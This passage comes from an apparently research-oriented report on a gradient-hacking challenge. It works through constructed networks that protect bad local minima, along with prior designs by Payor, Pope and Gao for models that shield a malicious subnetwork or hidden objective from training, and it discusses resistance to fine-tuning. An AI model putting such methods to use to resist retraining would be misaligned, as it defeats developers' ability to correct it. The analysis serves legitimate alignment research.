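Larsen's response to the proposal was "This feels like cheating to me". He granted that he had not been very precise about "feedforward neural network" and said that he had meant a fully connected one, in which parameters connect the gradient computation to the output. Specifically, he required that the network have the form

f(x, θ) = σₙ ∘ Wₙ ∘ … ∘ σ₁ ∘ W₁ [x, θ]ᵀ.

The calculation in this formula runs from right to left. The network puts its ordinary inputs and its trainable parameters into one list, [x, θ]. It multiplies the list by a weight matrix W₁, which has one entry for each connection from an item in the list to a unit in the first layer. It then applies an activation function σ₁ to the results, multiplies them by the next matrix, and so on up to the output. Every unit before the last layer connects to every unit in the next layer, so none can lack an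 outgoing connection.

A full set of connections achieves little if the designer can set some of them permanently to zero. Larsen therefore also had to restrict the weight sharing function, φ, which takes the w trainable parameters and returns a longer list of connection weights that fill the matrices. For the network a·x + a·a, φ takes a and returns (a, a).

He said that it was "kind of tricky" to exclude functions that always zero out their input, and offered two versions of the restriction:

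- **The covering rule:** φ is differentiable, and each connection weight can take every value from −1 to 1 as the trainable parameters range over all their possible values.
- **The duplicating rule:** φ can only duplicate parameters, so each connection weight is a copy of some trainable parameter.

The difference shows up in some ways of setting a weight from a single parameter θ.

| Weight on the connection | Values it can take | Covering rule | Duplicating rule |
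|---|---|---|---|
| θ | every number | allows | allows |
| 6θ | every number | allows | forbids |
| sin θ | −1 to 1 | allows | forbids |
| θ² | 0 and above | forbids | forbids |
| always 6 | 6 | forbids | forbids |
| always 0 | 0 | forbids | forbids |

The duplicating rule is stricter than the covering rule, although Larsen described it as the weaker condition. A copy of a parameter is differentiable and can take any value, so every function that the duplicating rule allows also satisfies the covering rule. The reverse is false, as 6θ and sin θ show.

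The hardcoded calculator fails under both rules. Its first connection has a weight of 6 whatever θ is, so that weight never takes the values from −1 to 1 and is not a copy of anything trainable. The numbers that the later units add fail for the same reason, because in Larsen's formula a unit can add a number only by receiving it along a connection, for instance from an input that equals 1 in every example. A calculator whose results aren't used also needs a weight of 0 on every connection from its units to the output, and both rules forbid a weight that is always 0. The main branch of the polynomial example fails too, because of its −3 and 3.

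The amended rules still allow bad local minima. The network a·x + a·a is a single fully connected layer whose two weights are copies of a, so it satisfies even the duplicating rule, and it still has its strict local minimum at a = −2 with a loss of 125. Wentworth's first step therefore still works under the amended rules, which are aimed at his second step.

### A gap in the covering rule

The covering rule does not quite exclude Wentworth's idea, though nobody in the comments pointed this out. The rule concerns the values a weight can take over all settings of the parameters, whereas conditions 2a and 2b concern only settings close to θ_g. A weight can therefore be constant near θ_g and take the required values elsewhere.

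For example, let g(θ) be 0 for every θ up to 4, and (θ − 4)² · sin θ for every θ above 4. This function is differentiable because both pieces have a value and a slope of 0 at θ = 4. Above 4, g oscillates with growing amplitude, so it takes every real value. We can now add g(θ) to each fixed weight in the polynomial network. The 6 becomes 6 + g(θ), the −24 becomes −24 + g(θ), and each missing connection becomes a connection with weight g(θ).

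The resulting network fits Larsen's formula if x equals 1 in every example and each layer has a unit that passes the 1 along, so that later units can add their constants. Another unit carries the output forward while the calculator finishes. Every weight is either θ or a number plus g(θ), and can take any value from −1 to 1.

For θ up to 4, however, this network is identical to the hardcoded one. That range includes the local minimum at 1, every starting point within 2 of it, and the setting near −2.10 where the loss is 0, so all three conditions hold as before. The calculator still has no effect on the output near θ_g.

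Larsen clearly did not intend to allow this, and a small change to the rule, requiring φ to be analytic, would exclude it. A weight that was constant over some interval of θ would then be constant everywhere, which the covering rule forbids. The duplicating rule excludes the disguised constants directly, because 6 + g(θ) is not a copy of θ.

Neither rule limits the activation functions, so a designer can also store constants there. A unit with the activation function z³ − 3z + 3 contains the constants −3 and 3, even if no connection has those weights. This would help a designer build a calculator under the duplicating rule, but it would not disconnect the calculator from the output.

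### Whether it meets the amended wording

Larsen made these changes in a comment, and the post still has the original wording, so someone who reads only the post can reach a different verdict from someone who also reads the comments. Wentworth did not reply to the amended version in the thread.

| Version of Wentworth's proposal | Original wording | Covering rule | Duplicating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
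| Calculator with trainable weights of its own | fails 2a and 2b | fails 2a and 2b | fails 2a and 2b |
| Hardcoded calculator | arguably passes | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |
| Hardcoded near θ_g only | arguably passes | passes literally, against its purpose | breaks the rule |

The first row is for the case where no other part of the network uses the calculator's weights and the calculator's connections to the output are zero near θ_g. Under the covering rule, those connections can be zero there only through a device such as g.

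The duplicating rule comes closest to what Larsen said he meant. Under it, a designer may still choose θ_g so that the weights connecting the calculator to the output are 0. But each of those weights is a copy of a trainable parameter, and condition 2 applies to every small push, including one that changes that parameter from 0 to 0.01. After that push, the connection carries the calculator's result towards the output, so the loss can depend on it.

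## Connecting the gradient calculator to the output

Larsen's amended rule requires the gradient calculator to connect to the output, and he thought this connection would destroy the local minimum. In two further comments under Wentworth's proposal, he argued that a network could plausibly estimate the gradient internally, but that the calculation depends on the true targets y. If a connection with a small weight ε leads from the calculator to the output, training will use the path from the network's internal copy of y to make the network output y. A push that makes the weight nonzero is enough to start this, so the network does not return to θ_g and condition 2a fails.

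### How the targets leak

The one-parameter network a·x + a² is a numerical example of the leak. Its targets are 15 at x = 2 and 3 at x = −2, but at its bad local minimum, a = −2, it outputs 0 and 8. A calculator that works out the gradient separately for each input must hold the target, y = 3x + 9. If we connect the unit that holds y to the output through a new trainable weight v, the output becomes a·x + a² + v·y.

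At a = −2 and v = 0, the errors (output minus target) are −15 and 5. The slope of the loss with respect to v is the average of 2 × error × activation, or (−15)(15) + (5)(3) = −210. Training therefore raises v immediately, even without a push. If a stayed at −2, the best value of v would be about 0.9, and the loss would fall from 125 to about 31. With both parameters free, training ends at a = 0 and v = 1. The original part of the network then outputs nothing, and the wire supplies the correct answers.

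Connecting the finished result, instead of y, to the output is no safer. At a = −2, the gradients for the two inputs taken separately are 60 and −60. They average to zero, as they must at a minimum, but a wire from the unit that computes them has a slope of (−15)(60) + (5)(−60) = −1200.

### What a linear output layer rules out

Larsen's argument becomes a short proof for networks with an ordinary linear output layer, meaning that the output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer:

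f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + … + vₘhₘ(x).

Each vⱼ is a separate trainable weight, and the activations h do not depend on these weights. Writing eᵢ for the error on example i, the slope of the loss with respect to vⱼ is

∂L/∂vⱼ = (2/n) Σᵢ eᵢ hⱼ(xᵢ).

At a point of zero gradient, the products of error and activation add up to zero for every activation in the last layer. In this sense, the errors are uncorrelated with the activations. If the sum for some activation were not zero, training could reduce the loss by adjusting that activation's weight.

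Now suppose that some weights c₁, …, cₘ would produce the targets exactly, so that yᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ(xᵢ) on every example. The error is then itself a weighted sum of activations, eᵢ = Σⱼ (vⱼ − cⱼ)hⱼ(xᵢ). Multiplying both sides by eᵢ and adding up the examples gives

Σᵢ eᵢ² = Σⱼ (vⱼ − cⱼ) Σᵢ eᵢhⱼ(xᵢ) = 0.

Every error is therefore zero, and so is the loss. Condition 1 requires some other setting to have a lower loss, which is impossible. The proof uses only the slopes of the output weights, so hardcoding the earlier layers would not help.

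This is a special case of a theorem that *Every Local Minimum Value Is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model* (Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling, 2019) proves for squared error and other convex losses. Under the theorem, if a network meets a condition that standard architectures satisfy, then at a zero-gradient point it does as well as the best weighted sum of the derivatives of its output with respect to each parameter. In an ordinary network, the derivative with respect to an output weight is the activation that the weight multiplies. The loss at a zero-gradient point therefore cannot exceed the loss of the best linear readout of the last layer. If other layers have direct trainable connections to the output (skip connections), the guarantee covers their activations too.

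Two related results show that a trainable route to the output can rule out some or all bad local minima. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, studied networks in which the input bypasses the complicated layers and is added to their result just before the output layer. He showed that no local minimum of such a network has a higher loss than the best linear function of the input, although he noted that ordinary networks do have non-global minima. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2019), in *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, added a single unit a·exp(w·x + b) to each output and a penalty on a². At every local minimum of the enlarged network, the original parameters are a global minimum of the original loss, and the added unit contributes nothing.

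Kawaguchi and Kaelbling's theorem does not settle the challenge, although it places almost no restrictions on the original network. Their original network does not read a, w or b, the challenge has no penalty term, and a designer who wants a bad minimum has no reason to add their unit. The theorem supports Larsen's suspicion that a single extra connection can remove a bad minimum, but it does not prove that every connection does.

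### A network that reads its own output weights

The proof assumes that changing an output weight only scales the activation it multiplies. But a network in the challenge receives its output weights as inputs, so increasing an output weight v also changes any activation that depends on v, which adds terms to the slope. An activation can then predict the errors perfectly while the slope of its weight is still zero.

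A small invented network illustrates this. Its training examples are x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1, so the target always equals the input. One unit in the last layer passes x to the output through the trainable weight v. A second unit computes x(v³ − v² − v) and connects to the output with a fixed weight of 1. The second unit's −vx term cancels the first unit's contribution, so the output is x(v³ − v²).

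| v | Contribution of the wire at x = 1 | Contribution of the second unit | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.089 | −0.011 | 1.022 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.109 | −0.009 | 1.018 |
| 1.466 | 1.466 | −0.466 | 1 | 0 |

v = 0 is a strict local minimum with a loss of 1, even though the last layer contains the correct answer with a trainable connection attached to it. Increasing v to 0.1 opens the path that Larsen described, but training closes it again.

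This depends on the second unit's weight being fixed, which both versions of Larsen's amended rule forbid. If that weight is trainable and we write it as 1 + q, the loss near the same point is about 1 + 2v² + 2qv. At v = 0.1 and q = −0.2 the loss is about 0.98, which is below 1, so the point is now a saddle point instead of a minimum. The loss falls because weakening the cancelling unit lets the answer reach the output. The example shows that the proof does not carry over to networks that read their own weights, but it is not a gradient hacker.

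### A calculator that holds only an average

Larsen's objection also depends on the calculator containing a separate representation of each target, which condition 2b does not require. In the network a·x + a·a, the calculator for 4a³ − 28a − 24 gives the same value on every input, and that value is zero at a = −2.

| Unit wired to the output, at a = −2 | Value at x = 2 | Value at x = −2 | Slope of the loss for its wire |
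|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 | 3 | −210 |
| Gradient for that input alone | 60 | −60 | −1200 |
| Full gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient at a = −2 therefore stays zero when a wire connects the full-gradient unit to the output. This removes the immediate leak, but condition 2a also requires the network to return after small pushes. After a push, the unit's value is no longer zero, and it is the same for every example. The wire can therefore raise or lower all the outputs together, which reduces the loss whenever the average error isn't zero.

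The effect is easy to calculate for the polynomial network from the previous section, which outputs θ³ − 3θ + 3. The target is 0, and at θ_g = 1 the error is 1. Let t = θ − θ_g be the distance from the minimum. For small t, the output is about 1 + 3t², the loss about 1 + 6t² and the gradient about 12t. We now add a wire of weight v from the calculator to the output, with v = 0 at the protected setting. The calculations that follow are our own.

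Suppose first that the calculator ignores v and goes on reporting 12t. The output is then about 1 + 3t² + 12tv. Squaring it and dropping products of more than two small numbers gives

L ≈ 1 + 6t² + 24tv = 1 + 6(t + 2v)² − 24v².

The loss falls along the line t = −2v, so the protected setting is a saddle point. For example, at θ = 0.9 and v = 0.05, the main branch gives 1.029 and the calculator gives −1.173, so the output is 1.029 − 0.059 = 0.970 and the loss is 0.942. Training from there moves the network further from the protected setting. Shamir faced a similar problem when his network's output weights were all zero. The gradient can be zero there even if a linear predictor would do better, but he proved that the loss must then curve downward in some direction.

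This calculator also breaks condition 2b. With the wire in place, the slope with respect to θ is 12t + 24v, but the calculator still gives 12t. At t = 0 and v = 0.05, it gives 0 when the slope is 1.2.

A correct calculator has to include the effect of its own wire. Let its report be αt + βv, with α and β unknown. The wire adds v(αt + βv) to the output, so the loss is about

1 + 6t² + 2αtv + 2βv².

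The slope of this with respect to t is 12t + 2αv. Condition 2b requires the report to equal the slope, so α = 12 and β = 2α = 24. Putting these values back gives

L ≈ 1 + 6t² + 24tv + 48v² = 1 + 6(t + 2v)² + 24v².

Every small push now raises the loss, so the saddle point has become a strict minimum. The extra 48v² arises because a push to v changes the slope for θ, which the calculator computes, and the wire carries that change to the output, where it increases the existing error. The sign of the error doesn't matter. If the error were −1, β would be −24 and the wire would lower an output that was already too low.

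Letting the main branch depend slightly on v makes the approximation exact. If the branch contributes √(1 + 6t² + 24tv + 48v²) − 12tv − 24v², the loss equals the quadratic formula and the report 12t + 24v equals its slope. This contribution differs from 1 + 3t² only in terms of fourth order and above.

But v is now a trainable parameter, so the network also needs an activation equal to the slope for v, which is 24t + 96v. The amended rule requires the unit that computes this slope to have a route to the output. If both gradient entries pass through wires of the same weight v, matching coefficients as before gives a different loss, 1 + 6t² − 24tv + 16v². This loss also has a saddle point, because it equals 1 + 6(t − 2v)² − 8v².

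Rauch's lecture notes on differential equations, *Gradient Systems*, give a standard test for such cases. The test uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss curves along its principal directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, gradient flow returns to the resting point from every nearby point. If any is negative, the resting point is unstable.

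| What the wire of weight v carries | Loss near θ_g | Eigenvalues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for θ, ignoring v | 1 + 6t² + 24tv | 30.7 and −18.7 | Saddle point |
| Correct slope for θ | 1 + 6t² + 24tv + 48v² | 102.4 and 5.6 | Strict minimum |
| Correct slopes for θ and v, added together | 1 + 6t² − 24tv + 16v² | 48 and −4 | Saddle point |

Giving the slope for v a wire with its own weight u leaves the same problem, because u is another parameter with its own slope. Letting that slope share the weight u also produces a saddle point. These calculations do not cover every wiring, so a cleverer arrangement might work. They show that a correct calculator can have a trainable wire to the output without destroying the minimum, which Larsen's objection seems to rule out. They also show that satisfying the rule for every gradient entry at once is much harder.

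### A one-parameter network made to order

The regress disappears if the wire has no weight of its own. In the following network, every connection weight is a copy of one parameter θ, so the network satisfies even the duplicating rule. The example is original to this report.

The network has one input x, one hidden unit and one output unit. The dataset has a single example, x = 0 with target y = 0, and the setting to protect is θ_g = 1. The network computes its output in two steps.

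1. The hidden unit receives θ·x + θ·θ, which is θ² because x = 0. Its activation function is σ₁(u) = 2(√u − 1), so for positive θ its activation is 2(θ − 1).
2. The output unit receives the hidden activation multiplied by θ, which is s = 2θ(θ − 1). It applies a second activation function, σ₂, and the result is the network's output.

We choose σ₂ so that the loss near θ = 1 is exactly 1 + (θ − 1)². Since the target is 0, the output has to be √(1 + (θ − 1)²). The output unit receives s and not θ, but near θ = 1 it is possible to recover θ by solving s = 2θ(θ − 1), which gives

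θ = (1 + √(1 + 2s))/2.

Substituting this into the formula for the output defines σ₂(s) for s near 0. For larger s, we bend the function smoothly down so that it reaches 0 at s = 4, the value of s when θ = 2.

| θ | Input to the hidden unit | Hidden activation | s | Output | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.2 | −0.18 | 1.005 | 1.01 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
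| 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 1.020 | 1.04 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At θ = 1.2, for instance, the loss is 1 + 0.2² = 1.04 and its slope is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the hidden activation. If the bend starts beyond s = 1, the formulas hold for every θ within 0.3 of 1, and the network meets each condition:

- **Condition 1:** the loss is 1 at θ = 1 and 0 at θ = 2.
- **Condition 2a:** the gradient is 2(θ − 1), so the distance from 1 shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), where t is now training time.
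- **Condition 2b:** the hidden activation is 2(θ − 1), which is exactly the gradient.

The mismatch at θ = 2, where the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0, does not violate condition 2b, which applies only near θ_g.

Unlike Wentworth's disconnected layer, this calculator is the only route from the network's inputs to its output. Near θ_g the output equals √(1 + g²/4), where g is the hidden activation, so the network computes its gradient and then uses the result to set its output. Deleting the hidden unit would change the loss curve.

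Larsen's objection fails here for two reasons. First, the wire's weight is θ, which is 1 at the protected setting, and no push can change θ without also changing everything else. Second, the output unit is flat at s = 0, where σ₂(s) is about 1 + s²/8, so a tiny change in the wire's signal has almost no effect on the output. The theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues does not apply either, because it requires the output to be a weighted sum of its own derivatives at every setting, and at θ = 1 the output is 1 while its only derivative is 0.

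The flat output unit is convenient but not essential. We could instead make the output layer linear and add a second hidden unit whose activation is √(1 + (θ − 1)²)/θ − 2(θ − 1) near θ = 1, again bending the activation farther from θ = 1 so that the loss reaches 0. Multiplying the sum of the two hidden activations by θ then gives the same output as before. This version is less interesting because the second unit subtracts whatever the calculator contributes.

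### Where the information is hidden

The construction works only because both activation functions were designed specifically for it. Designers normally choose an activation function such as ReLU or tanh and let the weights determine what the network computes. Here the weights carry almost no information, and σ₂ encodes the shape of the loss curve and the locations of the bad minimum and the better one. Larsen's amended rule permits this because it does not restrict activation functions.

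Mathematicians have long known that small networks become implausibly powerful when their activation functions can be chosen freely. *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron* (2016) proves by construction that one hidden unit is enough to approximate any continuous function of one variable on a bounded interval as closely as desired. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes a similar result, in which one specially built activation function works for all such functions and only the unit's weight and bias need to change. These results are a reason not to be impressed by what a one-parameter network with custom activation functions can do, but they do not themselves produce gradient hackers, because condition 2b requires an exact match and the weights in the challenge cannot be chosen freely when they have to be copies of θ.

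The example therefore shows nothing about ReLU networks. A ReLU in place of σ₁ would output θ², which is 1 at the protected setting, where the gradient is 0.

It also shows nothing about networks with many parameters. The output unit recovers θ from the single number s, and one number generally cannot identify two parameters that vary independently. A larger network would need an activation for every gradient entry and a route from each activation to the output. This requirement produced saddle points in the two-parameter calculation.

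It also doesn't show anything about datasets with many different examples. If we add an example with x = 1, the hidden unit receives θ + θ² on that example, and at θ = 1 its activation is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. The average over the two examples is then 0.41, although the gradient at θ_g has to be 0. New activation functions might fix this case, but the same two functions would have to work for every example at once.

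## The network with all weights set to zero

James Payor replied to the *Challenge* with a fully connected network that had no skip connections and all weights and biases set to zero. He called it his "troll example", and it contained no gradient calculator. He noted that ordinary training would not reach this setting, because developers start networks away from zero to avoid it, but he thought it showed "a basic ingredient in controlling the gradient flow".

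### Why the gradients vanish

The gradient of a weight connecting unit A to unit B is A's activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to B's input, averaged over the examples. In the all-zero network, at least one of these factors is zero for every weight. ReLU and tanh units output 0 when they receive 0, so every hidden unit outputs 0. The ordinary inputs are not zero, but the first-layer units they feed can affect the loss only through later weights, which are all zero. The network also receives its own parameters as inputs, but these are zero too.

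A linear output unit's bias is an exception, because it adds directly to the output. The slope of the loss with respect to this bias is twice the average error. When the network outputs 0, that is minus twice the average target, or −18 for the earlier targets of 15 and 3. Training raises the bias to 9 and leaves everything else at zero, so the network outputs 9 for every input, and the loss falls from 117 to 36. If the network has an output bias, training therefore moves it away from the all-zero setting unless the targets average zero.

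Payor had to exclude skip connections for a similar reason. If the input x also reached the output directly through a separate weight, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight at zero would be −2 times the average of x·y, or −24 on the same two examples.

### Two weights

The smallest version has one input, one hidden unit and no biases:

ŷ = u·v·x.

With a single example, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is (uv − 1)². The slope for u is 2(uv − 1)v and the slope for v is 2(uv − 1)u.

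| u | v | Loss | Slope for u | Slope for v | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | stays at (0, 0) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.980 | −0.198 | −0.198 | (1, 1) |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | (0.9975, 1.0025) |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.980 | 0.198 | 0.198 | (−1, −1) |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.020 | 0.202 | −0.202 | (0, 0) |

The origin is a saddle point. The sum u + v changes at the rate 2(1 − uv)(u + v), so it never changes sign. After a push that makes the sum positive, both weights end up positive, with uv = 1 and zero loss, and after a push that makes it negative, both end up negative with the same loss. The weights return to the origin only if the push keeps u exactly equal to −v.

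Adding a third weight makes the origin flatter but not stable. Suppose every weight starts at 0.001. Gradient flow takes about 3.5 units of time to bring the output halfway to its target with two weights, and about 500 with three. Payor's ingredient therefore gets stronger with depth, in that the network stays near zero for longer. This delay does not affect condition 2a, which is about where training ends, because gradient flow runs for unlimited time.

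### Larsen's objection

Larsen answered that "at least under most datasets" the zero network seemed to fail condition 2a, because it would not return to zero after its weights were perturbed. Without weight sharing, it fails under every dataset. Its output weights and bias are all zero, so its output is 0 whatever the hidden layers do. Changing any hidden weight to 0.1 therefore leaves the loss on every example the same, but condition 2a requires a strict minimum.

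The row for (0, 0.1) in the table is an example of this. Changing the target does not help. With y = −1 the saddle point remains, and training goes to uv = −1 instead. With y = 0 the loss is (uv)², so a network pushed to (0, 0.1) stays there, and the origin also has zero loss, which violates condition 1.

The argument needs at least one hidden layer. Without one, an ordinary network with a linear output is linear regression, and every local minimum of its loss is global.

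Condition 2b also fails. The hidden activations and the gradient are all zero at the origin, so they match there, but the condition requires them to keep matching when the weights change slightly. At weights (0.1, 0.1), the input is 1, the hidden activation is 0.1 and the output is 0.01, while both components of the gradient are −0.198.

### Sharing the weight

Weight sharing can stop training from escaping the origin. If both connections use the same parameter u, the output is u²x. With x = 1 and y = −1, the loss is (u² + 1)², which is 1 at u = 0 and larger everywhere else. The origin is then a true minimum that attracts training from every starting point. But the output can't get closer to −1 because u² can't be negative, so the origin is also the global minimum and condition 1 fails. If y = 1 instead, the origin is a local maximum.

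Letting the network read its own weight, as the challenge requires, repairs this. Suppose the hidden unit reads both x and u, each through a connection of weight u, and connects to the output with weight u. The output is then

u(u·x + u·u) = u²x + u³.

For one example with x = −1 and y = 1, the loss is (1 + u² − u³)². It is 1 at u = 0, 1.018 at u = 0.1 and 1.022 at u = −0.1. As u increases from 0, the loss rises to about 1.32 at u = 2/3, then falls to 0 at u ≈ 1.466. Training from any point below 2/3 returns u to zero. Near the origin, u² outweighs u³ and moves the output away from its target, while for larger u the u³ term dominates. All three connections are copies of one parameter, so an all-zero network can meet conditions 1 and 2a even under Larsen's duplicating rule. It still fails condition 2b, because the gradient at u = 0.1 is 0.343 and no activation has that value.

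### An all-zero network that meets every condition

Custom activation functions, like those in the earlier one-parameter network, can provide the missing match. The wiring stays the same, but now x = 1 and the target is 0.

1. The hidden unit receives u + u² and applies the function √(1 + 4s) − 1 to this sum s. Since 1 + 4u + 4u² = (1 + 2u)², the result is 2u for any u above −0.5.
2. The output unit receives u × 2u = 2u² and applies √(1 + z/2) to this value z, which gives √(1 + u²). For z above 0.5, we bend the function smoothly down so that it reaches 0 at z = 4, where u is about 1.414.

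Near zero, the loss is 1 + u² and its gradient is 2u, which equals the hidden activation. At u = −0.1, for example, the hidden unit receives −0.09 and outputs −0.2, the slope of the loss there. The loss is 1 at the origin and 0 at u ≈ 1.414, so all three conditions hold.

This network needs Payor's ingredient. In the earlier network, which protected θ = 1, the output unit had to be flat at the protected setting. Here the output unit has a slope of 1/4, and the gradient vanishes only because the hidden activation and its outgoing weight are both zero.

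The design also extends to several parameters. Each parameter θᵢ has its own hidden unit, which reads only x and θᵢ through connections of weight θᵢ and connects to the output with weight θᵢ. The output unit receives 2(θ₁² + θ₂² + …), so the loss near zero is 1 + θ₁² + θ₂² + …. With θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 0.2, the loss is 1.05, and the hidden activations, 0.2 and 0.4, equal the components of the gradient. Unlike the two-parameter calculator in the previous section, which ended at a saddle point, this network uses each parameter as the weight of the connection that carries that parameter's slope.

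This construction satisfies the original wording for any number of parameters, and the network uses the whole gradient to set its output. But the construction breaks Larsen's amended rule, because in a fully connected layer the first unit would also read θ₂. Its activation would then contain a term in θ₁θ₂, the loss would change too, and the two would no longer match exactly. It is an open question whether other activation functions could fix this. Like the earlier one-parameter network, this one depends on custom activation functions, so it shows little about ordinary networks.

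### Payor's suggestion for a real attempt

Payor did not present the zero network as a serious candidate. To look for a "true hacker", he would have the network reconfigure its downstream computation according to some model of its inputs, to change where the gradients go. He suggested modifying attention weights or saturating ReLUs. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, computes attention weights from its input, and they set how much each position draws from the others. A ReLU is saturated when its input is negative, and it then passes back no gradient.

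For example, a network might compute two answers, a and b, and output g·a + (1 − g)·b, choosing g from the input. If the loss is squared error and the output is too high by 1, the slope of the loss is 2g with respect to a and 2(1 − g) with respect to b. With g = 0.99 the slopes are 1.98 and 0.02, so nearly all the correction goes to the part of the network that computed a. With g = 0.01, nearly all of it goes to the part that computed b. Whatever sets g therefore influences which part training changes. But the loss also has a slope of 2(a − b) with respect to g, so training changes the part that sets g too, unless the two answers agree or that part is saturated.

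Saturation conflicts with condition 2a. If a ReLU is off on every example, its incoming weights are free parameters, so training does not restore them after a small change.

Parts of the idea predate Payor's comment. In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope (2021) searched for starting weights that would keep a small network's output at 1 even after training on sin(x). He repeatedly trained the network on sin(x) and adjusted the starting weights according to how far the resulting output had moved from 1. After 100,000 rounds, he had a network whose output stayed flat during retraining. Every ReLU feeding the last layer was off for every input, so only the output bias could still change, as in the zero network. Over 70 training steps, the flat output fell from about 1.68 to about 1. Leo Gao pointed out in a comment that a ReLU either passes information and exposes the network to gradients,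 or passes none and protects it. A model can therefore shield only the parts that training does not use. Pope's network also blocked the signal regardless of input, whereas Payor had in mind a network that would choose its route based on the input.

Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon had come closer to that with a 2020 proof in *On the universality of deep learning*. They designed networks in which some parts compute without being changed by training, while other parts cause training to change particular weights in a controlled way. The network uses those weights as memory and writes to them through training steps. Abbe and Sandon did this to show that networks trained this way can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn, so the control over gradients helps the network learn its task.

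The challenge uses gradient flow, but their training procedure takes one example at a time, in separate steps. They also prove that the version of their result that tolerates small gradient errors fails when each gradient averages over enough examples.

Nobody is known to have carried out Payor's suggestion under the challenge's conditions. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists seven later pages that link to the *Challenge*, dated from May 2023 to March 2026, and none of their titles mentions such a network. One of the pages, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (March 2026), says gradient hacking still lacks convincing empirical evidence. It considers whether a model could resist supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning further training on correct answers, when evaluators use it to bring out abilities the model is hiding.

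The post's evidence comes from attempts to make models hard to retrain. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance, optimises a model's parameters directly for that purpose, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo it. The post argues that a model acting only through its own activations and outputs has fewer options than those developers, so it should find it harder to resist retraining. That counts against Payor's idea in large models, though the post acknowledges that present methods of tamper resistance may not be very good.

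The challenge thread may have held another proposal. An account now displayed as "Past Account" also posted a top-level comment, but only the word "Deleted" remains.

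## Designs from 2021 and 2022 tested against the same conditions

People were designing gradient hackers by hand at least eighteen months before Larsen and Kwa published their definition. Three of the earlier designs are detailed enough to test against the *Challenge*: one that Leo Gao wrote up after the EleutherAI discussion, a redundancy scheme that a commenter proposed under Gao's post, and a toy model from 2022 that mixes a good model with a bad one. The designers had other aims and could not have known the conditions, so a design that fails here may still have been reasonable for its purpose. We invented the numbers in the worked examples below and devised the repairs to the designs.

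### The EleutherAI design

Gao's post of 5 September 2021, *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, describes a network with four parts:

- An honest subnetwork works on the task that the developers set.
- A malicious subnetwork learns a different task.
- An embedded objective defines that other task. Two functions turn each training input into a question and its answer, and an inner loss measures how far the malicious subnetwork's response is from the answer.
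- An enforcement mechanism spoils the honest subnetwork's output by an amount that depends on the inner loss.

Gao's example is a network that sorts research papers into categories. One function extracts the body of each paper, another extracts the abstract, and the malicious subnetwork has to produce the abstract from the body. Training can then improve the sorting by making the malicious subnetwork better at summarising, a skill the developers never asked for.

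A version with four numbers shows the mechanism. There are two training examples, x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1. The honest part outputs h·x. The malicious part outputs a number m, and its embedded objective is to make m equal to q, which is initially 3. The enforcement mechanism adds s(m − q)² to the output, with s = 1 at first. The network's loss is

L = (h − 1)² + s²(m − q)⁴.

Training starts from h = 1 and m = 2, where the loss is 1.

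| Parameters that training can change | Final m | Final q | Final s | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and m | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| h, m, q and s | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 0 |

The design works in the first row, where the malicious part ends up with the value that the embedded objective specifies. In the second row, the objective moves halfway toward the malicious part and the enforcement weakens. Gao expected that in a real network the objective would likewise drift until it became trivial, and that training would eventually disable the enforcement mechanism.

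The second effect is stronger if the malicious part can never fully succeed, as with summaries that are never perfect. Suppose the enforcement mechanism adds s((m − q)² + 1), so that some spoilage always remains. The slope of the loss with respect to s is then positive whenever s is positive, so training lowers s to 0.

The design therefore has to protect the two functions, the inner loss, and the enforcement mechanism from updates. The inner loss and enforcement mechanism are harder to protect because the malicious subnetwork's own training signal has to pass back through them.

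### Four ways to protect a subnetwork

Gao listed four forms of protection. The first is to use structure that the architecture already contains, since training cannot change what isn't a parameter. Gao thought this was the best option for the inner loss and the enforcement mechanism, and suggested using an attention layer. An attention layer compares a query with a set of keys and passes on each key's value, weighted by how well the key matches the query. The malicious subnetwork's response could be the query, the correct answer the key, and the honest output the value.

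Ordinary attention measures how well a query matches a key by their dot product, which a longer query can inflate. With a key of (1, 0), the query (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6, and the query (6, 8), which points in the same direction, scores 6. Gao noted that the idea would work if the layer first scaled keys and queries to unit length. Some architectures come close to this, but a designer cannot assume that a given network has the right structure.

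The second option, a stop-gradient, passes information forward but no gradient back. It cannot protect the inner loss or the enforcement mechanism, because it would also cut off the malicious subnetwork's gradient, but it could protect the two functions. A staircase function blocks the gradient without special software. Rounding down to a multiple of 0.1 turns 3.04 into 3.0, and a small change to 3.04 doesn't change the result, so the slope is zero. Gao doubted that a network could easily learn a staircase or that the staircase would last. A network made of continuous units can only approximate the jumps with ramps, and a ramp that rises 0.1 over a width of 0.001 has a slope of 100.

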